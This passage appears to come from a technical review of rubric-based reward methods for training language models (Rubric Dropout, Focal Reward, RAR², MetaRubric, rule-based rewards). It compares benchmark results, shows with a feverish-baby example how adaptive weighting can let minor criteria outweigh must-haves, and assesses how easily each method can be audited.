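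$$\text{mean}=(1-f)\sum_i w_i\delta_i,\qquad \text{variance}=f(1-f)\sum_i w_i^2\delta_i^2.$$

Suppose two answers each have a lead of 1 under the full rubric. The first gets its whole lead from one criterion, and the second gets 0.25 from each of four. With $f=0.5$, both leads average 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The training signal is therefore steadier for the answer that leads on several criteria. Yang and colleagues offer this only as an intuition.

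These are Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Training | HealthBench-Hard, peak | HealthBench-Hard, late | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. The 7-point gain in science is fairly convincing, but the 2-point gain in medicine could be noise. Two runs of 50% dropout with a 4-billion-parameter policy scored 26.2 and 23.1 in medicine late in training, compared with 23.2 for the full rubric. With the 8-billion-parameter policy, dropping about 60% of the medical criteria gave a lower score than dropping none.

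Near-duplicate criteria make dropout less effective. If three criteria reward the same thing, independent dropout at 50% removes all three only one time in eight. "Block dropout" groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group as a unit. It did better than ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons, but the 4-billion-parameter medical comparison used the weaker of two ordinary dropout runs. In the other pair of runs, ordinary dropout beat block dropout by 1.1 points.

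### Reweighting unmet criteria and removing noisy ones

*Focal Reward* recalculates the weights for every group of answers. It estimates how fully the group satisfies each criterion, giving more influence to answers with higher rewards. It then multiplies each criterion's starting weight by approximately $(1-P_i)^2$, where $P_i$ is this estimate on a scale from 0 to 1, and rescales the weights to keep their original total. Across three policies and six benchmarks, the average score was 1.4 to 2.5 points higher than with the best fixed method of combining scores. Answers were also shorter than with fixed weights.

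*RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead addresses noise in the judge's verdicts. The judge checks each answer in a group of 16 against each criterion five times. A statistical model then estimates the probability that differences between the answers explain at least half of the variation in their average verdicts. If that probability is below 55%, the criterion doesn't count for that group, unless its weight is 8 or more. The remaining criteria keep their original weights.

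This raised average scores on tests in medicine and other professional fields by 3.1 points for a 4-billion-parameter policy and 3.7 for a 30-billion-parameter one. The baseline also averaged repeated verdicts, so the gain comes from removing criteria. In a blind comparison of the smaller policies' medical answers, experts preferred the new method in 72 cases and the baseline in 9, with 19 ties. The gain depends heavily on the threshold. On HealthBench, the smaller policy scored 46.2 when no criteria were removed, 46.7 with a threshold of 40%, 49.7 with 55% and 44.6 with 70%.

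The two studies report conflicting results for POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the sampled answers differ. Yin and colleagues found that it beat an ordinary rubric, but Yang and colleagues found that it did worse late in training. Yang's team used a simplified version and tested on a separate benchmark, while Yin's team tested on held-out prompts from the benchmarks used for training. Either difference could explain the conflict.

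### Weights that follow the situation or the training

*MetaRubric* and *Focal Reward* may weight the criteria for the same prompt differently at step 50 and step 500, because the policy has learned to meet some criteria and not others. *RAR²* may drop a criterion between those steps because the judge gives inconsistent verdicts on the new answers. These changes depend on how training has gone, even though the user's situation is the same at both steps and each criterion should therefore be as important as before. The weights that a model writes for each prompt are meant to reflect that situation.

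The parent of a feverish baby provides an example. Suppose a must-have criterion, with weight 6, requires the answer to say when to go to hospital. A nice-to-have criterion, with weight 4, rewards advice to write down the baby's temperature. The policy misses the first in 5% of its answers and the second in 90%. If these are the only two groups and the failure rates stay the same, MetaRubric's update rule gives these weights:

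| | Write down the temperature | Say when to go to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| After five stages, without limits | 4.95 | 4.85 |
| After five stages, with limits | 4.80 | 5.00 |

Without limits on the weights, an answer that meets only the minor criterion would score higher than one that meets only the criterion about the hospital. The baby's situation is the same, and the minor criterion gained weight only because the policy often misses it.

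*MetaRubric* sets its limits to keep a frequently missed nice-to-have from outweighing a must-have. In the example, the limits keep the must-have ahead, but its lead shrinks from 50% to about 4%. The guarantee also covers only individual criteria, so two nice-to-haves together can still outweigh a must-have.

Neighbouring severity levels, however, can swap order. MetaRubric pairs each prompt with a version that changes one fact, and labels each criterion by how it changes between the two. It preserves the full order of severity only among criteria with the same label, so the weight of a should-have can rise to 6.0 while that of a must-have with a different label falls to 5.0.

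*Focal Reward* has no comparable limit. Suppose a major criterion starts with weight 3 and the answers score 0.9 on it, while a minor one starts with weight 1 and the answers score 0.4. After the adjustment, the weights are in the ratio $3\times0.1^2$ to $1\times0.6^2$, so the minor criterion counts 12 times as much as the major one. Starting from equal weights led to very similar adjusted weights as starting from weights written by GPT-4o (a cosine similarity of about 0.9). The judgements of importance in the starting weights may therefore have little lasting influence.

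Shifting weight towards unmet criteria is still a reasonable way to train. If the policy already mentions the hospital in 95% of its answers, giving that criterion more weight would gain little. This is risky, though, because the same weights also determine which criterion takes priority when two conflict. If the parent adds that the baby is hard to wake, the hospital advice becomes more important, but a rule based on failure rates would not increase its weight for that reason. MetaRubric can partly account for such a change because it labels criteria whose importance differs between the two versions of a prompt. Those labels come from the initial rubrics, not from updates during training.

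### Revising the rules by hand

With OpenAI's rule-based rewards, developers change the criteria and weights between training runs. Mu and colleagues describe an inner loop that fits the weights and an outer loop in which developers test the combined reward and revise the setup. If a trained policy lectures users in a new way, developers can add or reword a proposition, refit the weights in minutes and start another run. The fitted weights stay the same throughout a run, and they don't measure how important each proposition is.

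| Method | What changes | When | What a reviewer would need to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based rewards | Propositions and fitted weights | Between runs | One set of rules and weights per run |
| Online Rubrics Elicitation | New criteria and their weights | Every step | Criteria written during the run |
| MetaRubric | Wording and group weights | After each stage | Every accepted revision and weight update |
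| Rubric Dropout | Which criteria count | Every step | The original rubric and the random selections |
| Focal Reward | Weights | Every group of answers | The judge's scores and the weights they produce |
| RAR² | Which criteria count | Every group of answers | Repeated verdicts and removed criteria |

Online elicitation reacts fastest to a new kind of failure because it can add a criterion in the same step, but it is also the hardest to audit. Three passes through 1,500 prompts, with about eight new criteria per prompt each time, produce roughly 36,000 criteria that nobody has read before they are used. The human-written rubrics for those prompts contain 15,528. A reviewer could examine a sample afterwards, but a bad criterion would already have influenced the policy.

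MetaRubric's weights are easier to follow, since four severity levels and five labels allow at most 20 adjustments per stage. The wording of its criteria is much harder to review, because 45% of the 10,448 HealthBench criteria changed at least once. Reading only the final rubric would also be misleading, because that rubric worked poorly when used from the start of training.

Rubric Dropout is the easiest of the automatic methods to audit. People can check the whole rubric before training. The prompt's identifier and the step number determine which criteria count, so a reviewer can reconstruct every selection. But Rubric Dropout, like Focal Reward and RAR², can't add a criterion for a failure the rubric doesn't cover.

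With rule-based rewards, developers can approve the exact rules before a run, and those rules still describe the reward at the end. But a new failure can continue until someone notices it and starts another run.
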